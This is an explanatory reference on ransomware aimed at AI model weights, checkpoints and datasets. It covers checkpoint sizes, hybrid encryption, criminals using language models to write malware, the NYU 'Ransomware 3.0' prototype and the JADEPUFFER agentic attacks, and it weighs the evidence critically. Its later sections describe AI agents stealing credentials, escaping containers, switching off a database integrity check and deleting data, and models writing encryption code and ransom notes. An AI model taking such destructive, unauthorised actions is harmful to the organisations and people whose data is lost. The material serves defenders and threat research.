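# Ransomware and destructive malware aimed at AI model weights and storage

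## How models are stored and how ransomware works

Ransomware is malicious software that makes data unusable so that its operator can demand payment for restoring it. Its victims have included hospitals, police forces, universities and government offices, which all depend on records they cannot easily recreate. A trained AI model is also stored as files, which an intruder with write access can encrypt, erase or alter. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described ENCFORGE, ransomware whose target list includes model checkpoints, vector indexes and training datasets. Its operator worked through an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through tools, reads the results and chooses its next step.

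Public evidence on attacks of this kind is limited. Most of it comes from security vendors, which investigate break-ins or record intruders on honeypots (decoy servers that researchers set up for attackers to find).

### What a model is on disk

A neural network turns input into output by passing it through large arrays of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which hold what the model has learned. A 70-billion-parameter model has 70 billion of them. Developers usually store each weight in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes, so the weights alone take up 140 GB.

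PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists 30 weight files for a model that Meta released. Nearly all are between 4.3 and 4.7 GB, and they add up to about 131 GB. These are probably binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes each), which would make the total about 141 decimal gigabytes. The model also has a few very small files. A configuration file of 873 bytes describes the network's shape, an index of 58 KB records which array is in which file, and tokenizer files of under 20 MB determine how text becomes the units that the model reads.

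The 30 weight files are in the safetensors format, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a simple header followed by raw numerical data, with no executable code. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models, designed the format to replace pickle, whose files can run code on the machine that loads them.

Smaller copies of the same model also circulate. Quantization shrinks the files by storing each weight in fewer bits, which loses some precision. *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-GGUF*, a Hugging Face repository by the user mradermacher, offers versions from 26 GB to 75 GB. A developer who lost the original files could still run one of these versions but could not recover the exact original weights from it.

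Developers also save the model during training. Training takes months on thousands of processors, and some of them break. Meta's engineers had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, a figure repeated in *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The training program therefore saves a checkpoint at regular intervals so that it can resume after an interruption. Each checkpoint must hold much more than the weights.

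The extra comes from the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight after each batch of data. The usual choice is Adam. For every weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, which measure how the model's error changes as that weight changes, and another of their squares. These averages are Adam's first and second moments. Training also does its fast arithmetic on 16-bit weights while keeping a 32-bit master copy, because some numbers are too small for the 16-bit format to represent. Han and colleagues put the total at 14 bytes per parameter:

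| Part of the saved state | Bytes per parameter | At 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's first moment | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's second moment | 4 | 280 GB |
| Full training state | 14 | 980 GB |

Other sources give similar figures. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, uses a 912 GB checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model in its storage test. MLCommons reports speeds in binary units, so the checkpoint size is probably binary too. That would make it 979 decimal gigabytes, close to the 980 that 14 bytes per parameter gives. Readers may also see a figure of 16 bytes, which comes from *ZeRO* (2019). That paper counted processor memory during training, which includes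 two bytes of gradients that the 14-byte count for a saved snapshot leaves out.

Fourteen bytes per parameter is typical, but the figure can be lower. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes keeping each of Adam's moments in two bytes or one. Saving them that way would reduce the same model's checkpoint to about 700 GB or 560 GB, respectively.

Someone left with only a model's final weights can still run the model, but without the optimizer state they cannot resume training exactly where it stopped. According to *LLMTailor*, leaving Adam's moments out of a checkpoint can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training restarts.

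How much work a developer loses depends on the recovery point, the moment of the last clean copy. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators should save a checkpoint about every nine minutes, but that schedule is meant to limit losses from hardware failures. In the system that Han and colleagues propose, the training machines keep frequent small updates in memory and save full checkpoints less often to remote storage. If a whole rack of machines fails, only the remote copy is left. An intruder who can write to the remote storage can ruin that copy.

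A checkpoint is also usually split across multiple files, because each process writes its own part, called a shard. The MLCommons test uses 64 processes for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1,024 for a one-trillion-parameter model. If any shard is lost, the checkpoint no longer contains the full state.

Training artefacts are everything besides the weights that training needs or produces: datasets, checkpoints, adapters, logs, configuration and code. The smallest valuable artefacts are adapters, which are files of extra weights that specialise a larger base model. The best-known type, LoRA, expresses the change as pairs of small matrices. In one example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the adapter takes 6.3 MB and the full model takes about 700 MB. However, the adapter cannot be loaded without the original model, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*.

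Datasets can take up far more storage than a model's training state. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on a Swiss supercomputer. The model's training text, already converted to tokens, filled about 63 TB, some 64 times the full training state worked out above, and was stored in roughly 2,800 files. Each large token file had a small companion file recording where documents begin and end.

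A vector index is a searchable store of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages of text. It belongs more to the application than to the model. Software that answers questions from a company's documents converts each passage into an embedding, then looks up the embeddings nearest to the question. The index's owner can rebuild it if the documents and the embedding model survive.

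### Where the files sit

The fastest storage is a local disk in the training machine, where some developers write their checkpoints first. Large clusters add a shared file system, which every machine can use as if it were its own disk. The Apertus team moved its datasets from one shared file system to another built on solid-state drives because thousands of processes reading at once had made the first unsteady. Cloud users more often choose an object store, a service such as Amazon S3 or MinIO that keeps files in named buckets and serves them over a network.

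Many teams also keep a model registry, a catalogue of model versions, which may well be stored separately from the weights. MLflow, a common open-source tool for tracking machine-learning work, keeps its records of runs and models in a database, as MLflow's *Backend Stores* explains, and puts the large files in a separate store. By default that store is a folder on the local machine, but MLflow's *Artifact Stores* lists alternatives including S3, the Azure and Google equivalents and shared network drives. If an intruder destroyed only the database, the weights would still be readable, but the developer would be unsure which file was the production model.

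Where a model is stored determines what an intruder needs to attack it with ransomware. A program running on a training machine can open any file on the local disk or a shared file system that its user account has permission to open. To reach an object store, it also needs credentials for the service, which are often stored on the same machine.

### How an attack proceeds

A ransomware attack begins when someone breaks into a system. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026), guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the methods are the same as in other cyberattacks. For example, an employee opens a phishing email, a server runs software with a known flaw, or a password has leaked.

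The intruder spreads from the first machine to others, usually by collecting passwords and access keys until one carries administrative rights. Some malware spreads without a human operator. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to a Reuters count cited in *Cryptovirology* in Communications of the ACM.

The intruder next deletes whatever backups, snapshots and old versions the stolen accounts have permission to delete, because a victim with a good copy of the data has little reason to buy a decryption key. An immutable copy, which no account can change or delete before a set date, should survive this. The intruder then starts the locker, the program that encrypts the files. To save time on large files, a locker may use partial encryption, which scrambles some regions and skips the rest. *MLRan*, a 2025 dataset paper, uses "locker"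 for an older class of ransomware that blocks access to a device instead of encrypting files, but here the word always means the encrypting program.

Finally, the attackers leave a demand, normally a text file with a sum and a way to contact them. As Souppaya and colleagues describe, managers must then either pay and hope that the attackers keep their word, or refuse and try to restore operations themselves.

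### Why victims cannot undo the encryption

The first ransomware, the AIDS Information Trojan of 1989, used a symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The key was in the program's own code, where an analyst could find it. In *Cryptovirology*, Adam Young and Moti Yung (1996) worked out how an attacker could avoid this mistake, tested the idea with a contained experimental virus, and proposed countermeasures.

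Their method relies on public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Public-key operations are slow, hopelessly so for hundreds of gigabytes, whereas symmetric ciphers are fast. Hybrid encryption uses each for what it does well. In their retrospective for Communications of the ACM the two researchers set out the sequence:

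1. The attacker generates a key pair, puts the public key in the malware and keeps the private key.
2. On the victim's machine, the malware generates a random symmetric key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The malware encrypts the symmetric key with the public key, then erases the symmetric key and the original files.
4. The victim sends the payment and the encrypted key. The attacker decrypts that key with the private key and sends back the symmetric key, which unlocks the files.

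The malware encrypts the victim's files with a random symmetric key, then encrypts that key with a public key. Recovering the files requires the symmetric key, and recovering the symmetric key requires the matching private key, which was never on the victim's machine. Reverse-engineering the malware reveals only the public key. Trying every possible symmetric key is infeasible because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A key bought by one victim cannot decrypt another victim's files because the malware generates a new one each time.

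Young and Yung proved that the attacker has an advantage over the victim in undoing the damage, but only when the victim's computing power has realistic limits and public-key encryption is as strong as cryptographers believe. Against a victim with unlimited computing power, either everyone can undo the damage or no one can, including the virus writer. The proof also assumes that no backup exists, and Young and Yung note that a victim with one can clearly recover.

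Ransomware sometimes implements its encryption badly. If the programmer generates keys predictably or fails to erase them, victims may be able to decrypt their files without the attacker's help.

### Extortion with and without theft

In single extortion, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. Better backups made this less effective. *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025) describes how gangs then turned to double extortion, in which they copy sensitive data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. The victim can restore the files from a backup, but the gang can still leak the data. Some gangs also put pressure on third parties, such as the victim's customers, or flood the victim's servers with traffic. *MLRan* counts either tactic as triple extortion.

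The time needed to copy an AI developer's files varies enormously by file type. Over a connection running steadily at one gigabit per second, 140 GB of weights would take about 19 minutes, a 980 GB checkpoint a little over two hours, and a dataset the size of the Apertus one almost six days. An intruder in a hurry might therefore steal the weights and encrypt the rest without copying it. Threatening to leak weights gives the intruder no leverage if the developer has already published them, although the optimizer state and private data behind an open model may still be secret.

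A wiper destroys data beyond recovery. Young and Yung drew this contrast in 1996, when they distinguished their reversible attack from viruses that "simply erase files for annoyance", whose damage no one can undo. The boundary is less firm in practice, because ransomware that discards its symmetric key without first saving an encrypted copy is effectively a wiper, even if the attacker promises recovery. A victim who sees only scrambled files may be unable to tell which kind of attack it was.

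### Theft, alteration and loss

An intruder can harm a model in three ways, which correspond to the traditional goals of computer security. Theft breaches confidentiality because someone else now has the weights, though the owner's copy still works. Alteration breaches integrity. The file loads normally, but some of its numbers have changed, and the model may behave differently in ways that nobody notices for months. Loss breaches availability because the owner can no longer use the file.

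One intrusion can do all of this, and double extortion combines theft with loss by design. The harms still need separate treatment because a defence against one may not work against another. Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals the disk, but ransomware can encrypt the encrypted file again, locking the owner out just as it would with unencrypted weights. An alarm on large outgoing transfers may detect theft but miss ransomware that sends no data out. A backup can restore lost weights but cannot retrieve a stolen copy.

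This reference is mainly about loss, which also differs from theft in how the victim finds out. A thief may hope that the owner never learns of the copy, but Souppaya and colleagues observe that ransomware threatens an immediate and known effect on operations, often with little time to respond.

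## How criminals use AI to write ransomware and other malware

Working ransomware takes some skill to write. Its author must generate encryption keys and dispose of them correctly, find the victim's files on every disk and shared drive, and keep security software from stopping the program halfway. Language models can now do much of this programming. A competent criminal programmer may use a model for one function, while a criminal who cannot program may have it write everything. In a few cases, the malware itself contacts a model during the attack and runs the code the model returns.

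### Help with single tasks

Attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting, according to the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Google's threat intelligence group published in May. Google's evidence comes partly from misuse of its own model, Gemini, and partly from break-ins that its incident responders investigate. In February, Google had described productivity gains in malware development during the last quarter of 2025.

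Skilled programmers save time this way too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's model, to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products, within two hours of Claude generating them. Anthropic took the uploads, which came from three countries, as a sign that the malware might be in use. Malware authors also upload their own files to see which products catch them, so the uploads are weak evidence of victims.

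Google's analysts examined CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, and found long stretches of harmless code that an AI model had probably generated as camouflage. LONGSTREAM, for example, contains 32 separate checks for whether daylight saving time is in force.

A more serious case concerns the break-in that comes before any locker runs. In the May report, Google described criminals who were planning a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw was in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, and it let someone with a valid password skip two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that an AI model, though probably not Gemini, had helped to find and exploit it. The attack script was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity rating that the model had made up. Google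 told the vendor about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

This was the first zero-day exploit that Google's group believed criminals or spies had developed with AI. The flaw was a logic error. A developer had written a trusted exception into the login check. Conventional scanners look for crashes and mishandled input. Google argues that language models are better than these scanners at noticing code that contradicts its purpose.

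### A seller who could not write ransomware

Anthropic's report also contains the best-documented case of heavier dependence on AI. A seller based in the United Kingdom had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and had used Claude to develop, market and distribute it. The seller offered ransomware as a service, in which a developer supplies the malware and customers carry out the attacks. The ransomware alone cost $400. For $800, the buyer also got a web console and tools to control infected machines. A separate program for hiding Windows software from antivirus products cost $1,200. The seller advertised all of these as being for education and research.

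The product was conventional in design. It used hybrid encryption, with ChaCha20 for the files and RSA for the keys, and a separate tool could decrypt the files of victims who paid. It searched local drives and network shares, and it deleted the snapshots Windows uses to restore older versions of files. It encrypted only the first 256 KB of each file, which is less than 0.01% of a 4.6 GB weight file but enough to stop it from loading normally.

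Anthropic concluded that the seller did not appear able to write the encryption, or the parts that evade security software, without Claude's help. It also traced the product's development from basic encryption to features that hinder analysis and recovery, and then to more advanced ways of delivering the malware. The evidence for the seller's lack of skill is the record of conversations with Claude, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic did not say how many buyers there were or name any victims. Its account is good evidence that someone with little skill could put together a plausible product and offer it for a few hundred dollars, but it is much less clear how well the product worked in real attacks.

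A seller of this kind is also a problem for victims who consider paying. A locker that loses its symmetric key is effectively a wiper (see the previous section). An author who does not understand the encryption may not notice this fault or be able to fix the decryption tool when it fails.

Anthropic banned the seller's account and added new ways to detect when users upload, modify or generate malware. The ban cut off further development with Claude, but it could not affect copies already sold because the finished ransomware ran without any AI model.

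### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Conventional malware is a fixed program, so once an antivirus company has a copy from one victim, its products can recognise the same file elsewhere. Malware that calls an AI model carries plain-language instructions in place of some of its code, sends them to the model and runs the code it gets back. That code can differ from one victim to the next, but the malware needs a working connection to a model.

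Several malware programs that query AI models have appeared since mid-2025. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), citing Google's findings, reported that Russian military hackers used one of them, PromptSteal, against Ukrainian targets. It relied on an open model hosted by Hugging Face and was designed to move around a system and steal data. Google has also described PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, which request new code from Gemini so that security products have more trouble recognising them. In November 2025, Google still considered PromptSteal and another such strain "pretty nascent".

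According to Google's May 2026 report, the Android malware PROMPTSPY sends the Gemini model a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. It does this partly to pin itself in the list of recent apps so that it keeps running. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware and found no apps containing it in Google's app store.

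None of these is ransomware. The first known AI-powered ransomware was PromptLock, which the security firm ESET named and announced in August 2025 after finding samples on VirusTotal. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, to write scripts that searched for, copied and encrypted files. ESET had not seen it in a real attack. The samples turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded while testing it.

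Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, set out how the prototype works. A small program carries written instructions, an interpreter that can run scripts from memory, and the attacker's public key. The attack has four phases:

1. The model writes scripts that identify the computer and list the user's files.
2. It picks out the files that look most sensitive and tries to read them.
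3. It chooses whether to copy, encrypt or destroy those files, then writes a script to do so.
4. It writes a ransom note that mentions what it found.

After each script runs, the model checks the log for whether the script worked. If it failed, the model tries again with that feedback. Once started, the program runs without human involvement. The model writes the code that encrypts the files, but the public-key step is built into the program.

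The researchers tested two open-weight models on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each machine, with ten sensitive files hidden among a few hundred harmless ones. The models nearly always chose the action the researchers considered right for the machine, which was to copy files on the personal computer, encrypt them on the server and destroy them on the controller.

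| Result | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which it read out file contents, by machine | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Runs in which copying succeeded (personal computer) | 50% | 70% |
| Runs in which encryption succeeded (server) | 80% | 90% |
| Runs in which destruction succeeded (controller) | 90% | 100% |
| Encryption code that followed the cipher's specification | 1 of 8 | All |

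The last row matters most to a victim. The smaller model usually produced code that scrambled the files but departed from the published cipher, for example by reversing the order of bytes. Raz and colleagues note that an attacker could adapt the decryption tool to most of these errors, but that in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable or the encryption weak. They had already chosen a simple cipher so that smaller models could implement it. Open-weight models have improved since August 2025, so these errors are a poor guide to how well a model that a criminal could download today would perform.

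A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers priced at about $0.70 at the rates for GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest commercial model. That estimate looks high, because 23,000 tokens would cost at most $0.23 at GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens. Either amount is tiny compared with a ransom, and an attacker running an open-weight model would pay only for hardware and electricity.

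The experiment leaves out most of what makes a real attack difficult. The researchers assumed that the attacker was already on the machine, and the prototype does not spread to other machines, gain higher privileges or try to evade security software. They report that it left few of the usual signs of ransomware, such as long bursts of reading and writing, but it encrypted only nine files in the run they monitored. A program that fully encrypted a 980 GB checkpoint would have to write 980 GB, whether a person or an AI wrote its code.

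The test files included tax returns, password lists and controller settings. Both models did worst on the controller, where they found fewer than half of the sensitive files, possibly because those files mattered to the machine's operation but weren't obviously private. Model weights are operational files too, but their size and file extensions make them easy to find, so ordinary ransomware with a list of extensions can locate them without AI.

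Raz and colleagues warn that this kind of malware could look for a model already running on the victim's network, or steal the keys to a commercial one. This exposes AI developers in particular, since they are likely to have both. The researchers suggest blocking connections to outside model services, among other defences, but this would not stop malware that used a model inside the network.

Some criminals now let a model run parts of the intrusion as well. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described one such attack, in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. Google also reported that month that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompting to systems of several agents.

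### How common AI use is

The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) comes from a survey for Semperis, which sells identity security and recovery products. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries during the first half of 2026. THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026) notes that the sample included only organisations where ransomware had disrupted business.

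Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* counts two different kinds of attack as "linked" to AI. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they had been victims of an "AI-based" attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. The combined figure of 84% is correct only if no respondent is in both groups. Because the second group covers attacks on AI, the 84% would include a case where an intruder manipulated a company's AI assistant but a person wrote all of the ransomware.

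The 84% is also a share of victims, although both the CBS headline and Semperis's page present it as a share of attacks. Semperis found that 69% of respondents had been targeted more than once in a year, so the two shares could differ greatly. If 100 victims suffered four attacks each, and 84 of them saw signs of AI in only one of the four, AI would have played a part in 21% of the attacks.

A more basic problem with asking victims is that they usually can't tell whether a model helped write the ransomware. They see the ransom note, the encrypted files and perhaps the email that let the intruder in. Even specialists have to infer a model's involvement from traces such as the odd comments in Google's zero-day script, and compiling code into a finished program removes its comments. Victims who report an "AI-based" attack in a survey may be relying on little more than a suspiciously well-written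 email.

The same doubt applies to Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), in which 65% of victims said AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint, another security vendor, found that 47% of incidents began with a malicious link. AI could well have improved the messages carrying those links, which is different from writing malware.

Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, said in 2025 that most ransomware groups were not using AI to develop their ransomware. This was its analysts' judgement rather than a count. A year later, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said he assumed that every attacker was using AI "in some capacity" (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). The two views are compatible, because Hultquist's description would include a gang that only uses a chatbot to translate its ransom notes.

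Newer figures are inconclusive. In February, Palmer (2026) reported in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the security company CrowdStrike had found that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. That figure covers cyberattacks of all kinds, and the starting number may have been small. For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos asked victims how the intruders had got in. Malicious email accounted for 26% of attacks and phishing for 24%, while exploited software flaws fell by 14 percentage points to 18%. If flaws discovered by AI had already been driving ransomware at the time of the survey, the share of attacks that exploited software flaws would probably have risen.

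There is still no good count of how much ransomware criminals write with AI, and the 84% figure doesn't measure it. The share has probably grown since Recorded Future made its judgement more than a year ago, because models have become much better at programming.

### What model providers can do

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. In the New York University tests, the larger model often refused to write code that would read out private files, which explains its low score on that task. In the run that the researchers monitored, the attack still went ahead. The same model wrote the encryption code, and the refusal only made the ransom note less personal. Backup software routinely encrypts files, so a model may be less likely to refuse to write code that does this.

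Even when a model complies, the provider may notice the pattern of use and close the account. Closing the account works best against malware that calls a hosted model, since the calls should fail once the provider revokes the key. But Google found that PROMPTSPY's operators could send infected phones a new Gemini key, and that other attackers used intermediaries and automated sign-ups to keep getting new accounts. Detection can also be slow. Anthropic reported that a Chinese operator used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets.

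Providers also share indicators, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses that a known group uses. Anthropic passed indicators to partners after banning the accounts of a criminal who had used Claude in data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. It has also benefited from other companies' work. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts using infrastructure that Google and another security company had already exposed. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them before the group sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. But the group continued its campaign without Claude, and outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims.

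Most of these controls don't work on open-weight models. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, the developer cannot see the prompts and has no account to close. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because commercial providers block requests for ransomware and may suspend the user's account. The hardware is affordable, since the smaller model they used takes up about 14 GB and fits on a good desktop graphics card. The larger one ran on two data-centre cards.

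Where a model runs also affects who can stop attackers from using it. PromptSteal used an open model through Hugging Face, which could in principle have cut off access. A Google threat analyst told Axios that his team was still concerned about the program's use of an open model, because Google has controls over Gemini that it lacks over models run elsewhere. If the attackers had run the same model on their own server, only the server's host or network provider could have intervened.

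## How AI agents carry out ransomware attacks

An AI agent attacks a computer in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model corrects its approach and writes the next command. This continues until the model reports success or someone stops it. An agent can read an error message and try something else, whereas a conventional attack script often fails when a server responds in a way its author did not foresee.

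The New York University prototype ran a loop like this in a laboratory, on one machine at a time. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) reports that in late June 2026 a criminal used such a loop for extortion over the internet. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER.

Sysdig had already seen agents break into systems without deploying ransomware. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) describes an intrusion in May that began with a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook. The agent collected credentials within three minutes and was copying data out of an internal database in under an hour. In another case, an agent broke out of a container, the isolated environment an application runs in, and took the passwords and keys held by the software that manages the cluster.

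### The first JADEPUFFER campaign

Nearly everything public about the June attack comes from *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July by Sysdig, where Michael Clark directs threat research. The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier.

The agent began by searching the server for database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys to AI services and cloud accounts. It also copied the contents of Langflow's database. Then it scanned the internal network and found a MinIO object store that still accepted the factory username and password. The store's buckets included application data, backups and machine-learning artefacts. The agent listed the contents of each bucket, but Clark mentions it opening only files whose names suggested passwords or keys. The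 factory login normally gives full control of a MinIO store, so on a real server the agent could probably have deleted the models too.

Even in this routine work, the agent used the result of one command to choose the next. It asked the object store for a listing in one format and received it in another, so it wrote its next command to read the format it had received. Before moving on, it also set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

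The main target was a different machine, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service where applications look up their settings. The agent logged in to the database as root, its most powerful user. It then tried several ways of taking over Nacos, including adding an administrator account of its own. Clark gives exact times for that attempt:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Added the account, probably with a blank password entry because of a fault in its own code |
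| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried the factory login and, in the same step, prepared a new password |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the faulty account and created it again by a different method |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

The "31 seconds" in most accounts of JADEPUFFER is the time from the failed login to the corrected command. The successful login came 11 seconds later.

The agent next spent about eight minutes testing whether it could get from the database into the operating system. It then encrypted 1,342 Nacos configuration records with the database's own encryption function, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom demand in a new table. The code generated a random key and printed it once, but did not save it or send it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the records even by paying.

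The agent read the output of its commands, so the encryption key could have survived in a session log if the operator kept one. Victims could not count on this, so the ransomware was effectively a wiper.

Even a decryption key would not have restored everything, because the agent deleted entire databases after encrypting the configuration records. When one deletion failed because other tables depended on the data, the agent switched off the check that protected them, deleted the database and switched the check back on. According to the ransom note, the attacker had encrypted customer data, but the code that Clark published encrypts only the configuration records. Sysdig found no evidence that the deleted databases had been copied, although a comment in the agent's code described them as "already backed up" to another server.

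### The second campaign

The operator returned in July. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent entered the same Langflow server through the same flaw, this time with ENCFORGE, a finished ransomware program aimed at model files. Its ransom note gave the same contact email as the June demand, and both of Sysdig's reports list the same IP address as the attack's source. Anyone could have copied the email address from the first report, but an imitator could not have collected the ransom.

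The agent again searched for credentials. It also found that it could send instructions to Docker, the software that runs containers on a machine, which effectively gave it control of the whole machine. It then tried to download ENCFORGE from the attacker's server but left out the dot at the start of the filename, which may be why the download failed. A leading dot hides a file from ordinary listings.

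After this setback, the agent started writing tools to move the locker out of the Langflow container and run it on the host machine. Each version corrected a fault in the previous one. Clark counts six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, but his table shows seven versions over five minutes and 27 seconds. The final version was meant to copy the locker to the host, run a trial scan, start encrypting and count the locked files.

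Clark describes the result as a working escape from the container, but he doesn't report that the agent encrypted any files or explain where the locker would have come from. The script was written to copy it from a folder in the container where the agent had just looked for the file and not found it, though a later download may have succeeded. The published evidence from the second campaign shows that someone intended to destroy AI models and had a tool designed to do so, but not that anyone lost a model.

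It is also unclear how quickly the operator produced ENCFORGE. Clark thinks the operator moved from throwaway scripts to professional tools within days. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026) raises the possibility that the operator already had the locker before the first campaign. In that case, the June attack might have been a trial of the agent, and the operator would have progressed less quickly than Clark thinks.

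### How good the evidence for autonomy is

Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER an agentic threat actor, meaning an operator whose agent reads results and chooses each step without a person deciding along the way. Clark offers "four independent lines of evidence" that a model drove the June attack. All four come from the same recordings by the same company, so they are less independent than Clark suggests, and some support only a much weaker claim than the headline one.

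The agent's commands were full of plain-language comments explaining, for example, which databases offered the best return and which was the largest. People rarely annotate a command they will use only once, while language models do it by default. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code, but little evidence of who was running it, since a person can paste in a chatbot's code with the comments still there. An attacker could also fake such comments. Morin expects attackers to start falsifying a related trace, the wording that leaks from their prompts into the exploit code a model writes for them.

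The 31-second correction is much stronger evidence. In that time the agent sent two different commands, the second 15 lines long and aimed at the actual fault. A person using a chatbot would have had to copy the error, wait for an answer and paste it back, twice. Someone might barely manage that speed once, but it would be very hard to keep up. A conventional script can respond faster, but only to problems its author has prepared for, and this agent also dealt with the unexpected listing format and the blocked deletion. The simplest explanation is that no person was relaying commands between the model and the server while it worked on these problems.

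What happened between tasks is harder to establish. Morin argues that a person's involvement leaves noticeable breaks in the timeline, whereas an agent "doesn't pause". This test is sensible, but outsiders can't apply it to the June attack because Clark gives exact times for less than a minute of it.

In July, the gaps between versions of the escape script ranged from 22 seconds to two minutes and 24 seconds. The shortest gap came before a version that changed how the script communicated with Docker, which was a bigger change than some that took longer. A human programmer would normally spend more time on the bigger changes. The longest gap came just before the first version that would have encrypted anything. The agent may have been waiting for a trial scan to finish, or a person may have been deciding whether to go ahead.

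Clark also reports that the agent responded to text planted on the target, in sessions weeks apart, with an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. He does not reveal the text or the action. The response rules out a simple scanner, which looks for fixed patterns, but a person could also have read the text. Agents seem easy to lure this way. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), from Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, describes planting a text file that points an agent towards a decoy service.

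The agent's 600 or more separate commands are significant because they were all different and many depended on the result of an earlier one, which is the same kind of evidence as the correction. Their number matters less, since vulnerability scanners routinely send thousands of requests. Clark says the agent sent its commands in "a compressed window" but doesn't give the length, so nobody else can work out a rate and compare it with what a person could type.

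The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation as an example, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. Clark can't tell whether the model made up the payment details or the operator supplied them.

### What the human supplied

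Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers behind it and chosen the victim. Some headlines went further than the evidence. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) described an attack with "no human at the keyboard", which may be true of the attack itself but not of the preparation.

A person may also have supplied the most important password, the root login that opened the production database. Sysdig saw the agent collect many credentials but never saw it find this one. CyberScoop infers that someone had obtained the login in an earlier break-in. That is plausible, but the operator could equally have bought it, and Clark says only that the login's origin is unknown.

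The agent seems to have started with the password it needed to get from the first machine to a valuable one, which is often the hardest part of an intrusion. This weakens the claim that the model ran the operation from end to end. Its long search of the Langflow server may have contributed nothing to the attack on the database. The agent still had to take over Nacos, encrypt the records and write the demand, but root access made these steps much easier.

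CyberScoop also reports evidence that several models took part, but the only detail it gives is that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. A thief would collect those keys whichever model was running the attack, because they are worth money.

In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence analyst at the security company Expel, complained that many second-hand accounts of the case lost sight of the operator. Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but others were applying the name to the model. Walton thought the operator "appears unskilled", because this person had let the model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key, and had not provided their own Bitcoin address. He worried that people would blame the AI for a crime that a person had directed, and would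 fear that agents were choosing their own targets.

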